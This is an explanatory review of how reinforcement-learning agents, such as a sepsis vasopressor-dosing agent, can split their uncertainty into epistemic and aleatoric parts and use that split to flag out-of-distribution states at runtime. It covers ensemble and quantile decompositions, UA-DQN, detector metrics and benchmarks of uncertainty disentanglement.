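# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deployed reinforcement-learning agents: flagging out-of-distribution states at runtime

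## Two kinds of uncertainty and the states an agent does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers have applied it to robots, driving and the treatment of patients. After training, the agent normally follows a fixed rule that returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Detecting out-of-distribution states at runtime means noticing such inputs while the system is working, early enough for a person or a simpler controller to take over.

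An agent's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may depend partly on chance, so that the same action in the same situation ends well one day and badly the next. Or the agent may have had too little data, or too poor a model, to learn what usually happens. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard survey of the distinction. An alarm for unfamiliar states should respond only to epistemic uncertainty. If it also responded to chance, it would go off for every gravely ill patient, no matter how many similar patients were in the training data.

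### A dosing agent in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. When it drives blood pressure too low, doctors give drugs called vasopressors to raise it, usually alongside intravenous fluid. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes the choice of vasopressor as one of the few early decisions that clinicians make hourly at the bedside without a clear evidence-based answer. Reinforcement learning suits repeated decisions whose results appear only days or weeks later, and sepsis has become the field's usual medical example.

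*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) uses the records of about 17,000 patients to build a small simulated ward on which anyone can train an agent. Each time step lasts four hours. The *state* is the information the agent acts on at one moment. A clustering algorithm assigns each patient's measurements to one of 716 states, three of which only mark the end of an episode. The *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor, chosen from 25 combinations. *medR* (2026) still uses a similar set of actions, with five dose levels for each. The *reward* is 1 if the patient survives and 0 at every other point.

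A *policy* is the learned rule that maps a state to an action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many applications discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ for every step of delay, but Choudhary and colleagues set γ to 1 because survival counts the same whether it comes early or late. The expected return of a policy is then the patient's chance of survival. In this model, a policy that picks doses at random reaches 0.78 and the best possible policy reaches 0.88. These figures apply only to the model, which Choudhary and colleagues warn against using to guide treatment.

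The *Q-value* is the expected return of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A Q-value of 0.80 for a moderate vasopressor dose means an estimated 80% chance of survival if the patient gets that dose now and the policy's doses from then on. An agent with good Q-values only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Waiting for every patient's final outcome before correcting a Q-value would be slow and noisy. Temporal-difference learning corrects it after a single step, using the agent's own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the outcome. The most common version, Q-learning, applies this update:

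$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and action, *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the Q-value of the moderate dose is 0.80, and four hours later the patient is in a state whose best action has a Q-value of 0.90. The reward so far is 0, so the term in brackets is 0.10, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.81. Only the update at the last step of an episode uses an observed outcome, because every earlier estimate is updated from a later estimate.

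If the data contain almost no records of one of the 25 doses in the next state, its Q-value may be far too high by chance. The maximum in the formula selects such overestimates, and the update carries them back into the values of states that the data cover well.

### Three patients

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, define both uncertainties for an agent of this type. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability one would see on repeating the same action in the same state. Epistemic uncertainty reflects how well the model has learned from finite data, and it is high when, for instance, doctors have seldom prescribed a drug to a particular type of patient. The next section covers a more formal version, in which aleatoric uncertainty is the error that even the best possible predictor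 would make and epistemic uncertainty is any error the actual predictor adds. Three invented patients illustrate the definitions.

Suppose first that an agent has 2,000 records of one type of patient at the same dose, and 60% of those patients survived. Epistemic uncertainty is low because the standard error of that 60% is about one percentage point. But whether the next patient survives is still close to a coin toss, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Another 2,000 records would make the estimated survival rate more precise without making the next patient's outcome easier to predict.

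Suppose a rare type of patient has four records, all of them survivors, and nearly every such patient does in fact survive. The outcomes show no spread, so a measure of spread would rank this patient as the safest on the ward. But four records are weak evidence, because if the true survival rate were only 60%, all four patients would still survive about 13% of the time. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high and aleatoric uncertainty is low, and an alarm based on the spread of outcomes would flag the wrong one of these two patients.

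Festor and colleagues checked that estimates of the two quantities can vary separately in this way. In a small grid world with no randomness, they let the agent learn from only about 1% of the moves out of the central square, and the epistemic estimate rose there. In another grid, wind pushed the agent towards a cliff 20% of the time, and the aleatoric estimate rose where the wind mattered most. In a sepsis model that reduces patients to 752 states, the epistemic estimate was high only in states with few visits. They acknowledge that these are proofs of concept on small, simplified problems.

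The remaining case is a missing measurement. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cars on a highway. If the data include each car's driving time and distance but not its speed, the distances are random given the driving time, and data from more cars will not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. If speed is recorded but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty about other speeds is epistemic.

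Patients on the ward who look identical in the records might fall into two equal groups by blood lactate, a marker of failing circulation that this hospital did not record. In one group 90% survive and in the other 40%. To the agent they are a single type of patient with 65% survival, and the variance of the outcome is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Once the hospital records lactate, the average variance within the groups is 0.165, so over a quarter of the supposedly irreducible variance has gone without any change in the patients. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

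But each group now has half the records, so the agent knows less about either. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* that using fewer features lowers epistemic uncertainty but raises aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between the two therefore depends on what the agent observes. This matters a good deal in sepsis, where the link between a patient's true condition and what clinicians can measure is often ambiguous, as Nanayakkara (2021) notes in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*.

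A missing measurement can also bias the agent's estimates, which is worse than adding noise. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients with high lactate, and the record omits lactate, high doses will look deadly. More records of the same kind would make the agent surer of this mistake. A randomised trial could correct it, because doses would be assigned by chance rather than by severity.

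This is a problem for the textbook definition, which says epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition fails even in a simple case. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label is fixed by a hidden bit, and the training examples carry no information about it. More data from the first region never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second region removes it entirely. If a small share of the data does come from the second region, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share. For example, if one patient in 10,000 received a particular dose, a thousand more records of ordinary practice would do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty about that dose.

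Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better defined as uncertainty that *suitable* data could reduce, which may mean data from somewhere else. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that even a die roll is a physical process, so whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the division between the two kinds contradictory and proposes a replacement. Despite these objections, the division still works fairly well for a runtime alarm. The designers have already fixed which measurements the agent receives, and given those measurements, there is an answer to whether it had enough relevant data.

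Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians should closely watch how the patient develops when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and give the agent's recommendation little weight when epistemic uncertainty is high.

### Four things called "out of distribution"

Epistemic uncertainty describes the agent's predictions, whereas "out of distribution" (OOD) describes the situation. Researchers use the term OOD for at least four kinds of situation, and Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, complain that earlier studies reached no consensus on a definition. For each kind, the table gives one example from the ward and one from robotics or driving.

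| Case | Dosing agent | Robot or car |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | A patient with a combination of vital signs that hardly occurs in the records | A robot arm in a posture it never reached in training |
| Unfamiliar action in a familiar state | A very high dose for a patient type that doctors always treated with low ones | Full braking on a clear motorway, which no training drive contains |
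| Changed dynamics | A faulty pump that delivers half the dose the agent orders | Tyres with less grip, so that the same steering turns the car less |
| Corrupted observation | A displaced sensor that shows normal pressure when the pressure is low | Dirt on a camera lens |

Researchers have studied unfamiliar actions the most, because of the weakness in Q-learning described above. Choudhary and colleagues allow a dose in a given state only if the records contain it there often enough, with a threshold of 20 occurrences where earlier work had used 5. An agent that picks any other dose gets the average effect of the allowed ones. They deleted states in which no dose met the threshold from the model, but a real ward will still admit patients in those states, so a deployed agent will encounter unfamiliar states. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD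 State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that researchers have underexplored this problem by comparison, although it leads to uncontrolled behaviour once the agent is in use.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between the last two rows of the table. A *sensory* anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works, while a *semantic* anomaly changes how the environment works. They add that a corrupted observation may leave the agent with only part of the information it needs, which makes it a case of the missing measurement.

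Prashant and colleagues use two categories, state-based and environment-based. Their state-based category is wider than the one in the table because it includes states where outcomes are highly random even after ample experience. Under that definition, the patient type with 2,000 records and 60% survival could count as out of distribution. That seems a mistake for an alarm about missing knowledge. The term "unfamiliar" is better kept for states that the training data did not cover, or covered too thinly to support a decision.

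Two sources appear to disagree about changed dynamics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes them as a gap in knowledge, and therefore as epistemic uncertainty, while Prashant and colleagues hold that methods based on uncertainty estimates cannot detect them. Both can be right. When the pump fails, the agent lacks knowledge of the new situation, but its uncertainty estimate stays low because it depends on the state and the proposed dose, which both look familiar. The evidence appears only four hours later, when the blood pressure fails to rise as it did in training.

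All four labels refer to causes, but a detector receives only the stream of states and actions. A dead sensor that reads zero produces a state as strange as any rare patient's. A sensor that shows a value from hours earlier produces states that are individually normal. A failed pump first changes the dynamics and, if nobody notices, eventually puts patients in unfamiliar states.

### Why the policy gives no sign

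An agent of this kind picks the action with the highest of 25 Q-values, so it always picks one, even in a state it does not know. The clustering in the sepsis model behaves similarly. The standard procedure assigns a new patient to the nearest cluster, however distant, and the agent then treats a very unusual patient exactly like a typical member of that cluster.

Neural networks, which replace the table of Q-values when there are too many states to list, do not help by themselves. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a deep Q-network, the standard design, outputs a single number per action with no estimate of uncertainty. Other designs output a probability for each action, but with the usual kind of network these probabilities are provably overconfident for extreme inputs. Such a network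 is made of straight-line pieces, so its raw outputs generally keep growing as the input moves away from the data, and the gap between the favoured action and the others grows with them. The agent may therefore be most confident when recommending treatment for the most unusual patients.

The reward also comes too late to serve as a warning. In the sepsis model, it arrives only once, at the end. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the result as silent degradation, meaning that performance falls but nothing in the agent's output shows it.

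They also distinguish this problem from detecting odd images. An image classifier receives its inputs from outside, whereas a policy helps to produce its own next input. An agent that prefers higher vasopressor doses and less fluid than the doctors did will, after a few steps, bring patients into conditions that the doctors' treatment rarely produced, even without a fault or an unusual patient.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works out how such errors add up for an agent that imitates an expert from recordings. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of a mistake that takes it into unfamiliar states, and an episode lasts 18 steps, or three days on the ward. If the agent always recovers at once, it makes 0.18 mistakes per episode on average. If it never recovers and every later step is also wrong, the average is about 1.6, nine times as many. The error bound grows in proportion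 to the episode's length if the agent always recovers at once, and to the square of the length if it never does. Never recovering is the pessimistic assumption, since many real systems have some tendency to return to normal.

A known remedy is to train the agent on the states it reaches through its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. This works well where mistakes do little harm. On a ward, it would mean letting a half-trained agent treat patients to find out where it goes wrong. That risk is a large part of the reason to use an alarm instead.

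### How to score a detector

Nearly every detector scores how unusual each step is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Three measures recur in the literature.

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three anomalous cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal cases score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The anomalous case has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

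The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector in the example catches two of the three anomalies and flags one normal case in four. To catch the third anomaly, the threshold has to drop below 0.4, and the detector then flags two normal cases in four. Papers therefore often give the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, commonly 95%. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that missed anomalies may let a hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or train operators to disregard alerts.

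Detection delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the next alarm. If the pump fails at step 10 and the alarm sounds at step 13, the delay is three steps, or twelve hours of wrong doses. There are different conventions for counting anomalies that a detector misses, and the choice can change the average delay a lot. Mittag and colleagues treat a detector that never fires as if it had fired at the last step of the episode.

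AUROC can be misleading on sequential data. Faults in a test usually begin partway through an episode, so anomalous steps tend to come late, and a score that merely rises with time will look like a good detector. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by comparing each anomalous step with the same step of a run without the fault. One of their eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had a high average AUROC before this correction but scored only 0.539 after it.

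## Splitting an agent's uncertainty into two numbers

An alarm for unfamiliar states needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that randomness in the environment does not inflate. The usual method is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions for the current state. If outcomes in that state are random but the data are plentiful, all the networks should predict roughly the same mean and spread. If the data are thin, their predictions can differ. The comparison yields two numbers, one for the spread within the networks' predictions and one for the differences between them.

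### The law of total variance

Pick one of the networks at random, call it θ, and draw a return Y from the distribution that it predicts. Let μ_θ be the mean of that distribution and σ_θ² its variance. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so for this network the mean of Y² is σ_θ² + μ_θ². Averaging that over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

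$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu_\theta^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu_\theta]\big)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mu_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This formula is the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used it to separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks, and it is still in use. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) derives it again for networks that predict a mean and a variance.

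Two of the invented patients from the previous section show what it does. One type had 2,000 records and 60% survival, and the other had four records, all survivors. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a network that predicts a survival chance of p also predicts a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose five networks make these predictions:

| | Common type | Rare type |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
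| Average variance within networks (aleatoric) | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.00004 | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.142 |

An alarm based on total uncertainty would rank the common patient as more unusual than the rare one. The epistemic term ranks them correctly and is more than 500 times larger for the rare patient. But the aleatoric estimate for the rare patient is too high. It is 0.119 because some of the networks wrongly predict a survival chance of 60% or 70%, while the true value is close to zero because nearly every such patient survives.

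### Two ways to split the same predictions

Survival has only two outcomes, so the mean determines the whole distribution. Most returns can take many values, so two networks can predict the same mean but very different risks. Distributional reinforcement learning therefore learns the whole distribution of the return. QR-DQN, a common design, outputs several quantiles for each action instead of the single Q-value an ordinary deep Q-network gives. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the returns should fall. To learn the upper quartile, for example, training penalises a prediction three times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount. The penalty is then smallest when a quarter of the returns lie above the prediction.

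Suppose the return is the number of days out of ten that a patient spends without vasopressors, and two networks each predict three quantiles for the same dose:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Network B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Average of A and B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Variance between A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

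The formula above, which we call the mean-based split, works along the rows. It averages the two networks' spreads, (6 + 0.67)/2, to get an aleatoric uncertainty of 3.33. Both networks have a mean of 5, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work along the columns. Let y_i(θ) be the value that network θ predicts for quantile i. Their definitions are

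$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i(\theta)]\big)$$

The epistemic term is the variance between networks at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The aleatoric term is the variance of the averaged quantiles 3, 5 and 7, which is 2.67. This split also follows the law of total variance, but conditioned on the quantile instead of the network, and the total is again 3.33.

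The two splits classify 0.67 units of variance differently, an amount that measures how much A and B differ in spread. The variance in any table of this kind has three sources: differences between the networks' means, the spread of the averaged quantiles, and differences in the shapes of the predicted distributions around their means. The mean-based split counts differences in shape as aleatoric, while the quantile-based split counts them as epistemic, so the quantile-based epistemic estimate is never the smaller one. Clements and colleagues prove the matching result for the aleatoric term, that averaging each network's spread overstates aleatoric uncertainty whenever the networks predict different shapes.

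So a mean-based alarm would not go off for this patient, even though network A predicts that a quarter of such patients get at most two days and network B predicts at most four. Ignoring this difference does no harm if the agent only maximizes average return, since both networks give the dose the same mean value. But with enough data the networks would agree on the quantiles too, so their disagreement is a sign of thin data, and an alarm based on the quantile split is better at detecting it. This alarm will probably have a higher background level, because extreme quantiles depend on rare outcomes and networks may keep disagreeing about them in states that the data cover fairly well.

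### UA-DQN, from a windy cliff to the sepsis ward

Clements and colleagues built the quantile-based split into an agent called UA-DQN (uncertainty-aware deep Q-network) to address a flaw in using a single distributional network. The spread of such a network's quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty fairly well in familiar states, but in unfamiliar states the quantile values are themselves unreliable, so the spread mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

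Their definitions average over every network compatible with the data, weighted by plausibility. That would take many networks, so they derived estimates that need only two. The epistemic estimate is half the mean squared difference between the two networks' quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance of those quantiles. For networks A and B, this gives 1.33 and 2.00, not 0.67 and 2.67. The values differ because the estimators treat A and B as a sample from a larger population of possible networks, and the plain variance of a sample of two is on average half the population variance.

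Using two networks works only if the errors in different quantiles are largely independent. If both networks overestimate every quantile, their outputs are similar and the epistemic estimate comes out too low. Clements and colleagues tested the independence assumption on a toy problem. The outputs of a single network with 10 neurons per layer were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates, but with 100 neurons per layer, one network with twenty outputs came close to an ensemble of twenty networks.

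UA-DQN is designed for training. It explores where epistemic uncertainty is high and avoids actions with high aleatoric uncertainty. In one test, the agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. A path along the edge has an expected return of 4.8, but at each step the agent has a 5% chance of being blown off the cliff. A detour always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, the risk-averse agent with the covariance estimate fell least often. A variant that used the plain variance of the quantiles overestimated the risk, took longer to find the detour and meanwhile fell more often. Without the risk penalty, UA-DQN also beat other deep Q-networks on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games.

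They note that all the networks learn from the same one-step targets (the reward plus the estimated value of the next state), so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about that target and not about the full return. This disagreement can reveal a state and action that the agent has seldom tried. But in a familiar state, the networks may agree even when the treatment leads to unfamiliar states, and the alarm would then come only when those states are reached.

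Two years later, Festor and colleagues extended UA-DQN from games to deployment in the experiments outlined in the previous section. In the windless grid, only the epistemic estimate rose in the square they had deprived of data. The aleatoric estimate stayed small and nearly uniform across the grid, as it should where nothing is random.

The cliff grid, with its 20% wind, gave a less tidy result. The aleatoric estimate fell towards the goal because fewer gusts remained that could push the agent over the edge. But the epistemic estimate was higher in the squares far from the start, which the agent had visited less often because it kept falling off before reaching them. The wind therefore raised both uncertainties, by making outcomes random and by reducing the data from the far squares.

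For the sepsis agent, Festor and colleagues adapted an earlier model based on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The agent estimated both uncertainties for each of the 25 doses in every state. They plotted epistemic uncertainty against the number of visits and found that it was high only in rarely visited states. They proposed showing clinicians a confidence score derived from the epistemic uncertainty, next to a measure of how variable the patient's outcome is likely to be.

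The plot is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would work as an alarm. Festor and colleagues describe the visits in one place as coming from the patient records and in another as coming from simulated trajectories of the learned policy, and the two counts can differ if the agent doses differently from the doctors. Also, with 752 separate states, the rare ones can be found without an ensemble by counting the records. The method is useful only for continuous measurements, where no two patients are exactly alike and counting is impossible. Festor and colleagues name that setting as the open challenge.

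### Four requirements and how four estimators met them

In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues proposed four requirements ("desiderata") for a good pair of epistemic and aleatoric estimates. They tested them on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed arm and landing a small spacecraft. They combined a deep Q-network with four methods of estimating uncertainty. Ensembles and dropout (which switches off random parts of one network to get several predictions) use the mean-based approach. Deep kernel learning and an evidential network called PostNet are single models whose epistemic uncertainty provably rises far from the training data.

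Two of the requirements concern sampling from an uncertainty. An agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty picks one plausible model at random and takes the action that looks best under it. An agent that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty draws one possible outcome for each action and takes the action whose drawn outcome is best.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains longer in one environment | Follow the estimate during training | Only PostNet's estimate fell; the others rose or did not settle |
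| Epistemic sampling learns from fewer samples than aleatoric sampling | Train with each strategy | Held for dropout, ensembles and PostNet |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | Replace every state with random noise and compute the AUROC | Very high for deep kernel learning and PostNet, poor for dropout and ensembles |
| Epistemic sampling generalises better than aleatoric sampling | Use each strategy in noisy and altered environments | Epistemic sampling earned more reward |

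Deep kernel learning produces a single uncertainty estimate, so Charpentier and colleagues could not fully include it in their comparisons of sampling strategies. They also perturbed the states, actions and dynamics by varying amounts. Deep kernel learning and PostNet consistently gave higher uncertainty when the states were noisier. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods offers guarantees for them.

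The ensemble results weaken the case for both splits described above, since both rely on disagreement among several networks. The ensembles were poor at detecting pure noise in place of the state, which is about as crude an anomaly as one can devise. The tasks were tiny, each result rests on five training runs, and the outcome depends on how one trains the networks. Even so, the experiment shows that a mathematically correct split does not guarantee a useful alarm, because both splits return low epistemic uncertainty if the networks happen to agree on an absurd input.

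Under the four requirements, the epistemic estimate need not stay low when the environment is merely random. The first and third rows of the table matter most for an alarm, and an estimator that made no split could satisfy both, because total uncertainty also tends to fall as the agent learns and to rise in unfamiliar surroundings.

### What followed

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applied the combination of ensembles and quantiles to driving, and later work replaced the two networks of UA-DQN with larger ensembles.

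Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, start from a more formal definition. Let T be the target that the network is learning, which varies by chance, and let Q be the network's estimate. The total uncertainty is the expected squared error, and it has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-Q)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\mathbb{E}[T])^2\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[T]-Q\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

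This is the formal version mentioned in the previous section, with the true mean of T as the best possible prediction. The epistemic part does not depend on the number of networks or on whether they agree.

Ensemble disagreement can therefore miss epistemic uncertainty. If the true mean is 5 days and every network predicts 7, the networks do not disagree, but the epistemic uncertainty under this definition is 4. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) relates the mean-based split to the textbook division of a model's error into bias and variance. In those terms, disagreement captures the variance between models but misses any bias they share. The earlier case of unrecorded lactate, where high doses look deadly because the sickest patients received them, would produce this kind of shared bias.

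Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add a term for the distance between the prediction and its target. They use the result to decide which stored experiences an agent should replay, so that it does not keep returning to random events. On 57 Atari games, this outperformed the usual practice of replaying the experiences with the largest errors. The added term is of little help to an alarm, however, because the agent has no target yet when it chooses an action, and the target available one step later consists largely of the agent's own estimate for the next state.

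In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights and let it ask an expert controller for advice when it is uncertain. They consider two measures of epistemic uncertainty, both based on disagreement between networks. One is the average distance between the networks' quantiles, which would be 1.33 days for networks A and B. The other is the variance, across networks, of the mean of each network's worst predicted outcomes. If we use the lower quartile in place of that mean, A and B still differ, with 2 days for A and 4 for B. This second measure would miss networks that disagree only about good outcomes, which may be acceptable, or even welcome, in a safety alarm.

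Their system requests advice when either kind of uncertainty is high. Their example is a junction with a blocked view, which calls for caution however often the car has been there. Success rates rose by 5 to 7% over the same agent without advice. The rule is sensible during training, but it combines two signals that an alarm for unfamiliar states has to keep separate.

### Do the two numbers measure different things?

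The two terms add up to the total by the law of total variance, but the law doesn't guarantee that the term labelled "epistemic" responds to missing data or that the term labelled "aleatoric" responds to chance. The largest tests of whether they do have been on classifiers, which predict a label for an image or a record and take no actions.

For classifiers, researchers usually replace variance with entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible labels. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. Suppose one network gives a patient a 90% chance of survival and another gives 10%. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both networks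 predict 50%, the full 1 bit is aleatoric.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Twelve of the methods produce predictions that the entropy formula can split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. If the rank correlation were 1, both estimates would put the images in the same order, and an alarm would gain nothing from the split.

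Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators. They found a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest of the observed correlation to the formulas. But nearly all the methods reached only 0.37 to 0.46 against the same annotator data even when the task was to predict aleatoric uncertainty, so this measure is too coarse to show how strongly the true uncertainties overlap.

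Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that no exact split exists. They write mainly about chatbots, but the core of their argument applies more generally. Researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose the data leave only two possible models, one that predicts certain survival and one that predicts certain death. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain possible. If it means distance from the training data, the example does not give enough information to determine it.

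Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves errors that no amount of data will remove. Some researchers count these as aleatoric, because they are irreducible for a straight line, while others count them as epistemic, because a better model would remove them.

Kirchhof and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that under any of these definitions someone who lacks knowledge of a situation also lacks knowledge of how random it is. For example, the 0.67 units of disagreement between networks A and B are uncertainty about the amount of chance. That uncertainty is both epistemic and aleatoric, so one split counts it as epistemic and the other as aleatoric. Both splits are arithmetically exact, and the choice of label is a convention.

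*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) responds to the correlation evidence by arguing that correlation alone is not enough to distinguish a good split from a bad one. If the two true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be too. For example, on a ward where the rarest patients are also the sickest, a perfect split would give those patients high values for both numbers.

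They propose two criteria instead. Each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and not with the other kind (orthogonality). Consistency alone is not enough, because an estimate of total uncertainty would satisfy it for both kinds. The requirements proposed by Charpentier and colleagues have the same gap.

To test the criteria, de Jong and colleagues changed one uncertainty at a time. They retrained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. Then they shuffled 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. They tested four ways of producing several predictions, using two image datasets, a table of wine measurements, and recordings of brain activity. Most estimates were consistent, but none of the methods was fully orthogonal.

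For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the entropy split gave an epistemic estimate that followed the shortage of data almost perfectly and hardly reacted to the shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015). Its aleatoric estimate failed because it was also strongly correlated with the shortage of data (about 0.95 in absolute value). A variance split modelled on the mean-based formula did badly across the smaller datasets, and its epistemic estimate rose with label noise (a correlation above 0.7). That is the worst fault for an alarm, and the formula is the one closest to what reinforcement-learning agents use.

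How the networks were trained also made a large difference. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble on CIFAR-10 whose members all started from the same pretrained network. Its epistemic estimates became very small, and the two uncertainties were almost completely mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of their result. A driving agent that reuses a pretrained vision network could have the same problem.

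In the noise test, De Jong and colleagues assume that the true epistemic uncertainty stays roughly constant when labels become noisier. This is open to question, because noisy outcomes make an average harder to learn. With 100 records, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for a 60% survival rate and 1.4 for a 98% survival rate. A good epistemic estimate should therefore rise somewhat with noise when the number of records stays the same, so the ideal correlation is not quite zero, although a strong correlation is still a problem.

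### What this leaves for a runtime alarm

An alarm needs only the epistemic estimate, so the aleatoric estimate can be poor as long as the epistemic one is high in unfamiliar states and low in familiar states with random outcomes. The ImageNet ensemble shows that a classifier can come close to this on average. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the estimate works for single cases, and an alarm has to be reliable for each patient. Their experiment also removed data evenly from every class, whereas an unfamiliar state lies in a particular region where data is missing. They warn that separated uncertainties are not ready for high-stakes use without thorough testing in the specific application.

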